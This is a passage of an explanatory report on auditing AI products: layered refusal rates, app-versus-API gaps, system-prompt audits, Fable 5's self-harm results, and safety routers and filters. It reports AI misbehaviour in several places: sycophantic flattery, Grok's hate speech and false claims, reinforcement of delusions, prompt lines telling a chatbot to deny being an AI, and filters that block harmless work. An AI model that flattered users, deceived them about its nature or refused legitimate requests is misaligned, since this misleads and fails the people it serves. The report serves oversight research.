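| Off | Off | 10 | 2% |
| On | Off | 50 | 10% |
| Off | On | 150 | 30% |
| On | On | 170 | 34% |

A test of the model alone would report a refusal rate of 2%. Tenants meet a rate of 34%, and both figures are correct.

The filter raises the refusal rate by 28 percentage points without the prompt and 24 with it, an average of 26. The prompt raises it by 8 points without the filter and 4 with it, an average of 6. Together, the averages account for the full 32-point rise from 2% to 34%. The filter has the larger effect in every comparison, so it is the deciding layer here. For a tenant's complaint, the most useful comparison starts from the system tenants deal with, which has both layers on. Removing the filter from that system would cut refusals from 34% to 10%, while removing the prompt would cut them only to 30%.

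The Shapley value is an averaging rule whose shares always add up to the total. The investigator builds the system one layer at a time, notes how much each layer adds, and averages each layer's additions over every possible order. The prompt adds 8 and the filter 24 when the prompt goes first, while the filter adds 28 and the prompt 4 when the filter goes first. Both orders total 32, so the averages do too. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the rule to teams of models, lists the conditions that only this rule meets in full: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares add when two separate measurements are added together.

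The next step is to ask how far chance could have produced these differences. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent runs, the usual approximate 95% interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*].

For the filter with the prompt on, this gives 24 points, plus or minus 4.9. If someone repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

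| Change | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the filter, prompt off | +28 | 24 to 32 |
| Add the filter, prompt on | +24 | 19 to 29 |
| Add the prompt, filter off | +8 | 5 to 11 |
| Add the prompt, filter on | +4 | −2 to 10 |

Five hundred runs per condition are plenty to establish that the filter matters but, as the last row shows, too few to establish that the prompt adds anything once the filter is on.

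The same goes for the interaction between the two. Separately they add 28 and 8 points, a total of 36, but together they add 32. Some shortfall is likely because the filter has fewer answers to block once the prompt has caused some refusals. But the interval for this 4-point shortfall runs from a shortfall of about 10 points to a surplus of about 2. Ruling out zero would take roughly 1,300 runs per condition.

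Repeated runs of the same question may not be independent. Suppose the supplier had used only 50 different questions and run each ten times. If every question gets the same result each time, the repeats add no information. If the filter changes the result for 12 of the 50 questions, the interval runs from about 12 to 36 points. Sending 500 different questions through both conditions gives more precision than the table shows. If the filter only ever adds refusals, comparing results question by question narrows the interval to about 20 to 28 points. Wang and colleagues account for the dependence between runs of the same question by resampling whole questions instead of single runs.

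The number of combinations doubles with each layer, so two layers need four conditions and nine need 512. At 500 runs per condition, nine layers require 256,000 runs. Full tests are feasible for small systems. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five scaffolding components. It reports 183 violations of diminishing returns, in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, the reverse of the charity's case. Testing each component alone on a bare model would therefore have underrated some of them. The interference between components also reversed between a smaller and a larger model, so a finding about layers may not hold for a different model.

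*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) presents an earlier benchmark that applies the same averaging to modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Both works aim to measure or improve performance, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

### Who can run which test

The supplier could fill in all four rows of the refusal table because it controls the filter and the charity let it vary the prompt. Investigators without that access could fill in fewer rows.

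| Investigator | Can change | Would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider using the app | The question | 34% |
| API customer, such as the charity | The question, its own system prompt, some settings and tools | 30% without the prompt, 34% with it |
| Insider, or auditor with an insider's controls | Every layer in the example | All four rates |

If the charity removes its system prompt and calls the API directly, as in the middle row, it could easily mistake this for testing the bare model. It would then report that the model refuses 30% of questions, fifteen times the true figure, without suspecting the filter.

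An API request still passes through the provider's serving software, and may also pass through routing and safety checks. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the ability to disable safety classifiers as something a company must grant evaluators. They warn that safeguards on the commercial product can hide what the model itself can do. A high refusal rate in such an evaluation can look reassuring even though the model still has the capability.

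Auditors often describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers define these terms differently. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, which can include switching the classifiers off. Their grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals and the classifiers' responses, and their white-box access gives full access to the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for someone who has the logs, prompts, tool records and search database but cannot look inside the model. Two "grey-box" audits could therefore have examined nearly opposite parts of the same product. Readers of an audit should look for a list of the layers the auditor could change.

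Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an imaginary AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can replay the logged requests against the prompts and database it controls. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator with access only to inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the agent's behaviour, and can be less confident in the conclusion. Neumann and Singh add that typically no single party can observe every component. Even an insider usually has access to only one company's systems, so a complete test may need several companies to cooperate.

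They have little obligation to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often no more than an ordinary API and remains at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places external researchers and civil-society groups at the black-box level. Time is also limited. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. A week may be enough to run one condition well, but is unlikely to be enough for a full set of combinations.

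### Comparing an app with its API

One useful test for outsiders is to send the same questions to a consumer app and to the API of what is nominally the same model. This changes many layers at once, so it can show that the layers around the model matter but not which of them are responsible.

In the most thorough comparison, Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They ran each question five times, with fresh browser profiles and personalisation switched off. The API scored 3.4 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. When they resampled only the questions within these benchmarks, the gap was 3.2 points, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6. The wider interval is the safer guide to other tasks because it allows for the gap to differ between benchmarks.

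The average hides large differences. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app. The app was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question agreed 94.8% of the time in the app, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The team then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This lowered the API's consistency to near the app's but left the typical accuracy gap almost unchanged, at 6.4 points instead of 6.5. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the average of 3.4.) Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. These results make system prompts and sampling settings less likely explanations for the gap but don't rule them out, because the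 circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The team also could not confirm that the app and API used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from the model itself.

Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or take their side. Overall, the app was more sycophantic than the API for every product except DeepSeek. For one measure, they presented a quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view, and counted how often the model cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT did it 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

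For ChatGPT with GPT-5.3, this result does not match what Wang and colleagues found with the same kind of paired quarrels. In their test, the app cleared both sides 3 points *less* often than the API, which could be chance. The two teams drew different samples, and Wang and colleagues used enterprise accounts, but it is unclear from either study whether these differences explain the conflict. A single app-to-API comparison is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is for other users.

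A layer may greatly change one feature of the answers while barely affecting their content. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and the API three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98% of the app's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, against 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 67% and 99%. The medical content differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clinical concepts in GPT-5.3's answers overlapped by 0.615 between app and API, and by 0.653 between repeated runs of the same system. Most of the disagreement between app and API therefore also occurs when the system is unchanged, so the 0.615 figure alone would make the app's effect look larger than it is.

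Scarso and colleagues found the starkest contrast in refusals. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but in none of the 20 through the API, where it rated the claim 25 every time. An evaluator who used only the API would have missed the refusals.

Neither the ChatGPT app nor the API is consistently safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared 20-turn conversations in the app with conversations through API versions that OpenAI provided to mirror it. With GPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as the app did. With GPT-5, the app showed more, but the difference was smaller. One API version reversed its behaviour within two months, so reports of these figures should give the date as well as the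 model name.

### Where the test can mislead

A layer with a small average effect can decide the most serious cases. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 tenants write because they face eviction the next morning, and a line in the system prompt makes the assistant refuse all five. That line adds only half a percentage point to the overall refusal rate, which looks negligible in a table of averages next to the filter's 26 points. A random sample of ordinary requests may contain no serious cases, so the investigator has to define them beforehand, collect enough of them and report them separately.

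An average can also misrepresent the individual results. In Scarso and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim a mean score of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. But thirteen of the fifteen web runs returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the bare zeros as a breakdown, not as a verdict on the claim. Anyone who saw only the mean would have thought the web version was firmly sceptical.

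In an AI product, as in Parcoursup, the last layer to act may not be the one that decides. Neumann and Singh describe an imaginary workplace chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages from the employee about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier labels the case a mental-health crisis. A language model then writes the reply while the company's system files a formal report. Swapping the language model would change the wording of the reply. To find out why the report was filed, an investigator would instead have to rerun the message without the added history, and then with a different classifier.

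## Examining the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest layer of an AI product to read because it is ordinary prose, while a model is a very large set of numbers. By switching the prompt off, an investigator can learn how much it changes the answers. Reading the text can also show what its writers wanted, and whether they wanted it for the user's sake or their own. But models don't always follow their instructions, so an investigator has to read the prompt and then test the product.

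### Who wrote which instruction

A prompt that looks like a single text usually has several writers. Neumann and colleagues describe fixed rules set by the developer, defaults that the deployer may change, and preferences that users may add, which rank lowest. The housing charity could therefore limit its assistant to tenancy questions, but could not allow it to help build a weapon.

Even the deployer may not see all of this text. In August 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks system prompts, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. The model gave the correct date, which could not have come from its training data. When Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. OpenAI had apparently inserted a system prompt of its own, and Willison's did not replace it.

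More instructions can arrive during a conversation. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces, in English, the prompt that the AI company wrote for its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. In long conversations, the company attaches one of them to the user's own message. An auditor who copies the prompt at the start of a chat will miss any reminders sent later.

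For each instruction, the auditor should record who wrote it, who can change it and what outranks it. The auditor can then test whether the assistant follows the official ranking by giving it a case in which two instructions conflict. Suppose the developer's rules require the assistant to give a crisis line whenever someone mentions suicide, while the charity's prompt limits it to tenancy law. A tenant writes that there will be no reason to go on living after the eviction. If the reply gives only the notice period, the assistant has followed the lower-ranking instruction. Authorship can also matter in court, since judges in Shanghai have jailed two developers over prompts they wrote for a companion app.

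### Whose interest an instruction serves

Some instructions serve both the user and the company. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, about US export controls that had made the company suspend access to two models in June 2026. The notice instructs Claude to confirm the suspension accurately, which helps users because the suspension happened after the model's training, and to refer people to Anthropic's own statement. An auditor can't tell from the text alone whether the notice is candour or public relations, but could ask Claude about another company's trouble with regulators and see whether the account is equally gentle.

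Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such judgements systematic in *AISPA*. They reviewed 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants, and sorted the instructions by eight dimensions, each linked to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Dimension | Example that protects users | Example that works against them |
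|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Make clear that it is not a person | Never admit to being an AI |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip an action without telling the user |
| Privacy | Warn users when others will see their data | Use personal data without mentioning it |
| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume a command worked if nothing appears |
| User agency | Do only what the user asked | Steer the talk elsewhere and never close it |
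| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Apply no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | Respond to distress before anything else | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Feel free to be offensive |

Lin and colleagues score spans, which are continuous pieces of text that each carry one instruction and are usually a sentence long. They leave out spans that only make the product work. For example, they exclude an instruction to save users' preferences with a memory tool but include a clause that forbids saving sensitive information. A span scores +1 on a dimension if it protects users and −1 if it works against them, and it can score on several dimensions.

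Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, first proposed more spans than the team expected to keep. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and could add spans the model had missed. Three experts reviewed the remaining spans and kept a score of −1 only if all three agreed. The final dataset contains 2,420 scores on 1,818 spans. Lin and colleagues do not explain how these totals relate to the 3,249 instructions.

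All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had one in every dimension, and 14 of those were general chatbots. Protective instructions often appeared in the same prompt as instructions that worked against users. Although only 74 scores, 3% of the total, were negative, 34 products (39%) had at least one instruction that worked against users.

More products fell short on user agency than on any other dimension, at 18%. Many of these were coding assistants and agents instructed to carry out plans without first asking the user. Whether that is a fault is debatable, since some people choose an agent so that it won't keep asking. The experts set aside another 29 spans as a grey area, including an instruction for a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

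The team also ranked companies. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective scores and 0.1 problematic ones, while Venice, which sells a lightly restricted chatbot, averaged 2.0 protective and 3.0 problematic. Longer prompts tend to get higher counts. Between 2024 and 2025 the average number of protective scores rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective scores per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth.

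A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not need an instruction about them in its system prompt. The 24% therefore measures how complete the prompts are, and the products could be safer or less safe than it suggests.

### Where the prompts came from

Lin and colleagues took the prompts for their audit from six public collections on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than directly from the companies. Volunteers post prompts there that companies have disclosed or that someone has extracted from a product. The curators said they extract each prompt several times in separate chats, because a model is unlikely to make up the same instructions twice.

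The team also compared copies of each product's prompt across collections. It measured overlap as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart in another collection, but only 22 of those overlapped with their counterpart by more than 70%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low overlaps mainly to different dates and to how much text each collector captured. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full tool descriptions, had 237,000. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the score depends partly on which copy the auditors picked. Even a close match proves little if one collector copied from another.

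Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is also biased because companies that guard their prompts well are less likely to be in it. Nobody can tell whether the missing prompts are better or worse for users. The 39% therefore applies to 88 texts that volunteers could obtain, some of them out of date, and is not an estimate for AI products in general.

### Reading successive versions

Comparing versions of a prompt shows what its writers wanted to fix. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) found that Anthropic had cut back its rules about bullet points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Breunig takes such edits as a sign that developers must keep adjusting prompts to each model's quirks and to changes in the product.

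Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the same update added a long section on lyrics, within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The update also dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking. Dropping them would look like a loss for user agency under the AISPA method, but the rules may have gone because the model needed them less. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was already less likely to promise unlimited availability, at least in conversations about eating disorders. Only a test could confirm this explanation.

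The best-known record of system prompt changes is for xAI's chatbot Grok, which had two scandals in 2025. In May, an unauthorised change to its prompt led Grok to make false claims about a "white genocide". According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promising to keep them up to date. The public record therefore begins after the May incident.

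Neumann and colleagues report that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July scandal over Grok's hate speech, but that explanation probably belongs to May. The July record includes a line, which xAI itself had published, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 9 July.

On 12 July xAI added a similar line, which permitted politically incorrect responses where the earlier one had encouraged them. On 15 July it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity and added one that required Grok to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. These edits suggest what xAI thought had gone wrong, but they don't show that the deleted line caused the hate speech.

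To find out, someone would have to send the same posts to the same version of Grok with and without that line. An outsider could only approximate this test, because xAI also puts its own prompt in front of API requests to Grok. The public record might not have exposed the May change either, because someone who alters the live prompt without permission has no reason to update the copy on GitHub.

### Why the text is weak evidence of behaviour

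*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) objects to treating prompts as proof of safety. A prompt shows what a developer intends, but its effect on the answers varies with the wording, the length of the conversation, the model and the other safeguards. A regulator who approves the text may be certifying only good intentions. A company could also write a prompt to please the regulator while using further training to make the model behave differently.

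Nobody can calculate a model's answer from its system prompt, whereas a Parcoursup candidate could calculate a score from a programme's formula and their own marks. Terms such as "accurate" or "ideologically neutral" make checking compliance harder still, because two auditors may disagree about which answers comply.

The objection that a model may ignore its system prompt has less force when the instructions are harmful. A line that tells a chatbot to deny being an AI is evidence against the company that wrote it, even if the model ignores it, while a protective line is weak evidence in the company's favor until someone has shown that it works. Obedience also isn't always desirable. Anthropic tests how readily its models follow harmful system prompts, and in June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than its predecessor.

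To test one instruction, an auditor can run the same conversations with the full prompt, with that instruction removed, and with no prompt. The conversations should include cases the instruction covers and similar ones it doesn't, since a rule about suicide may also make a model refuse a student's question about a suicide in a novel. The results hold only for the model tested. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, has a section on instructions written for earlier models.

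### Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system card, a report on its tests of the model. In the summary, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said it had "largely dealt with" these, along with some weaknesses in child safety, by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site.

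Anthropic gives the figures in section 4.3 of the card. Its experts wrote descriptions of imaginary users, a Claude model played those users, and the team counted the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table also includes results for three later models, from the September card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
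| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 failed in 42% of conversations, compared with 4% on claude.ai. The 14-point margin on the 42% figure suggests a test of only about fifty conversations, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. If the margins are 95% intervals from independent samples, the true gap is between about 23 and 53 points. Testing single replies would not have revealed the problem, because Fable 5 responded safely to 99.3% of risky requests even without a system prompt.

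The regression is less certain than the effect of the prompt. Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model Anthropic compared with Fable 5, scored 70% without a prompt. Fable 5 scored 12 points lower, but the margin of error is about 19 points, so the drop could be chance. However, Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and judged Fable 5 slightly weaker overall.

They found four recurring faults, and the prompt of 9 June has something to say about each.

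| Fault in the model | Instruction in the prompt | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested substitutes for self-harm | Suggest none that cause pain or imitate the act | Less frequent |
| Offered a diagnosis the user had not mentioned | Name none unless the person raises it | Less frequent |
| Agreed with avoiding professional help | Acknowledge bad experiences but keep a path to help open | Partly reduced |
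| Treated self-harm as an effective way to cope | A general rule against reinforcing self-destructive behaviour | Responded less to the prompt |

"Largely dealt with" fairly describes the score on claude.ai, but it fits the last two faults less well. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, and again reported only partial success.

The published figures also can't be used to measure the effect of the June update itself. They compare the whole prompt with no prompt, and earlier versions had already improved other models' scores. Measuring the update's effect would require testing Fable 5 with the old prompt, a test the results table doesn't include.

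A system prompt doesn't improve every score. In long conversations that tested child safety, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92% of the time without a system prompt and 85% on claude.ai. Readers of a system card also need to check whether each score was measured with the prompt. In June, Anthropic reported political even-handedness only with the prompt and results from a standard social bias test only without it.

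### Who protects users of other products

The claude.ai prompt does not apply to products that other companies build through the API. In those products, the model's behavior depends on its training and whatever the developer adds. Anthropic describes its approach to self-harm as a combination of training and added measures, including the claude.ai prompt. The classifiers introduced with Fable 5 don't make up for the missing prompt, because they cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology.

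In the system card, Anthropic encourages developers of these products to apply "comparable safeguards" wherever users may be in distress. But Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to meet additional conditions in its usage policy.

Anthropic publishes the relevant instructions, so developers can at least copy them. They should still repeat the test, because the charity's instructions to stick to tenancy matters and keep replies short might weaken the copied text. A developer who has read only the card's summary might not realise there is anything to copy.

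A US helpline for eating disorders has permanently closed, and the claude.ai prompt tells the model to direct people to another one. Anthropic warns that without this instruction, the model may still recommend the closed helpline. A wellness app built on Fable 5 without it could therefore give users a number that no longer works, even though Anthropic knows about the fault and has corrected it on its own site.

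The weakness has also persisted in newer models. Three months later, Anthropic found much the same gap in Fable 5.1 and said it was still exploring how best to respond in such conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates that model's mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, which had scored 69% without a prompt. Anthropic had said in June that it was working on a solution in training. A prompt is a reasonable emergency repair because a company can change it in minutes, but by September it was serving as a permanent repair.

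### What developers publish and leave out

Few developers publish their prompts. In a late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their leading systems, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the company posted a prompt of 31,881 characters when it launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

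Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the index to these texts, covers only the "core" prompts of claude.ai and the mobile apps. Willison points out that it omits Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where the model acts on a user's files and can do more damage than in a chat.

The core prompt isn't complete even for claude.ai. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, and asked the model about it. Claude described detailed rules for using the tool and said they came from blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular features. Other blocks cover memory, web search and file creation. Claude's account is consistent with the longer copies that collectors have extracted, though a model's description of its own instructions is not reliable proof.

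xAI's collection included prompts for Grok on its website and on X, and the text it adds to API requests. The institute's list does not mention the prompts for Grok's personas. Outsiders exposed some of those in 2025, including one for a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret cabal runs the world, as Lin and colleagues recount. A reader of the published files could have concluded that Grok had no such instructions.

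### Whether prompts should be public

Users seem to want more openness about system prompts. Neumann and colleagues analysed official and leaked prompts to find out what topics they cover, then surveyed 109 people. The participants particularly valued privacy and freedom from bias. They overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and have some influence over them, though how much depended on the behaviour at issue. Lin and colleagues report that nearly 90% wanted greater transparency, and over 70% gave trust as the main reason.

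The survey is large enough to show that the wish is common among those asked, but it doesn't show that they would read a published prompt. The Fable 5.2 prompt is about 5,000 words long, so most users would probably rely on journalists, researchers or a good summary. Publication still helps them if someone else reads the prompt.

Companies have three main reasons for keeping system prompts secret. The first is security, since an attacker who knows the instructions can more easily write text that hijacks the model. Some prompts have resisted extraction, so the usual reply, that prompts leak anyway, is only partly convincing. But when a prompt is already on GitHub, refusing to publish it mainly hides it from people who don't look for it.

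Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold parts of a system prompt than to withhold all of it. A prompt may contain months of work on how a product plans a task or uses its tools, but rules about honesty, privacy and distress are rarely what makes a product valuable. The AISPA distinction between instructions that make the product work and those that affect users' interests could guide what a company may black out.

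Companies also fear that users will find ways around rules they can read. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, because in its Fable 5 prompt it instructs Claude to state the principle when refusing a request on child-safety grounds, but not which details prompted the refusal. Yet Anthropic publishes that instruction, which suggests that a company can disclose a rule without revealing exactly how it detects violations.

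Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release and the text stays confidential. The auditors would check each prompt against common standards for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. Prompts that passed could receive a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a report on what to fix.

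This would answer most of the objections about security and trade secrets, and it would cover the many products whose prompts nobody has leaked. But a certificate would not explain individual answers. The tenant who got the wrong answer about a deposit would learn that the charity's prompt had passed an audit, but not which instruction, if any, had shaped that answer.

Auditors who read the prompt in confidence would also have evidence only of intentions. Neumann and colleagues would want them to see the history of changes, including the reasons for each change and who approved it. They also call for tests of the prompt's effects in different settings and languages, repeated after every update. These checks would take a lot of work, while anyone with access can edit the prompt in a minute. A certificate issued for Grok's prompt on 9 July 2025, for example, would have been out of date by 12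 July.

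## Examining model routers and filters

An auditor who obtains a system prompt can read it, but routers and filters usually act on a score that users never see. They can replace an answer, or the model that writes it, without any change to the prompt. In three disputes between September 2025 and June 2026, users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products objected that the companies were doing this without telling the people affected.

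### From a score to an answer

A filter's classifier scores how likely a request or a draft reply is to belong to a restricted category, and the software compares that score with a threshold. Suppose a tenant asks the housing charity's assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix when treating mould, and a chemistry classifier scores the question at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tenant gets an answer if the threshold is 0.7, but the software treats the question as a risk if the threshold is 0.5.

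The right threshold depends on whether the company is more worried about missing dangerous requests or flagging harmless ones. Recall is the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged requests that really are dangerous. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the drop can be large because dangerous requests are rare.

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 900 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. If the company lowers the threshold until the filter catches 99% of dangerous requests, it might also wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The filter would then stop 90 more dangerous requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

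Companies often use two stages to reduce this cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on a coding model, describes a fast classifier that picks out text about cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower model then judges how dangerous the selected text is. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 also has two stages, but its first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

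OpenAI tested its slower model on prompts and replies that experts had labelled.

| Text checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The coding model's replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the replies the filter flagged were false alarms. The test set included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so this rate may not hold for ordinary traffic. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous requests and that the filter would sometimes block low-risk work.

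Once the filter has flagged something, the company still has to choose what the software does next.

| Outcome | What the software does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Lets the request and reply through | The chosen model's reply |
| Refusal | Blocks the request or stops the reply | A message or an error, sometimes halfway through a reply |
| Fallback | Sends the request to another model | A complete reply, with or without a notice of the switch |
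| Altered response | Keeps the chosen model but changes how it behaves | What looks like a normal reply from the chosen model |

How much a false alarm harms the user depends on the system's response as well as the score. The tenant with the mouldy wall can look elsewhere after a refusal, but may trust an answer that the software was designed to make vague or incomplete.

### ChatGPT's safety router

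In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen the model GPT-4o complained about some of its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could send a message to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. The router chose separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

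OpenAI had a good reason to try this. According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-4o that spring had made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Another model might well give a person in distress a better answer.

But OpenAI had first presented such routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and Turley's description covered far more conversations. The Decoder also reported on a technical analysis by a user, who found that the router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's persona, to a stricter model. One user's analysis can't establish how often this happened, and Turley gave no error rate.

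Telling users which model is active only when they ask does little for those who do not suspect a switch. Even users who ask may not learn which model wrote the reply that worried them. Because the router chooses a model for each message, ChatGPT could correctly name the model answering the question when a different one had written the earlier reply. If questions about the model's persona trigger the router, asking might also cause a switch.

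### Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed that it would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". But *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, said only that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". Someone who read only that announcement would not have known that their requests could go to a different model.

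On 12 February a paying user noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response, and asked on the forum Hacker News whether others had seen the same thing (*Ask HN*, 2026). In a follow-up, the user wrote that the problem had come back even after an identity check that was supposed to restore access.

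OpenAI added notices in stages.

| Date | What users could learn |
|---|---|
| 5 February | From the system card, that some traffic would go to an unnamed, less capable model |
| 12 February | From detailed logs, that GPT-5.2 had answered a particular request |
| Undated help page | That the fallback was GPT-5.2, and that notices had reached a test version of the command-line tool |
| Probably 17 February | From a warning in the Codex app, that the selected model had been downgraded |

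The last date is inferred from the app version number, 26.217, under which OpenAI listed the new warning. On its undated help page, *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI promised notices in all its Codex products "in the next few days". OpenAI therefore disclosed the policy from the first day, but for about a week or more it did not tell many of the people whose requests it had rerouted.

According to the page, OpenAI was mostly checking accounts but planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Account-level checks could have disrupted ordinary programming, because earlier requests can affect how the system treats a later, unrelated one. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that were locking people out. Complaints like this show that some users were angry, but not how often the system made errors.

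### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

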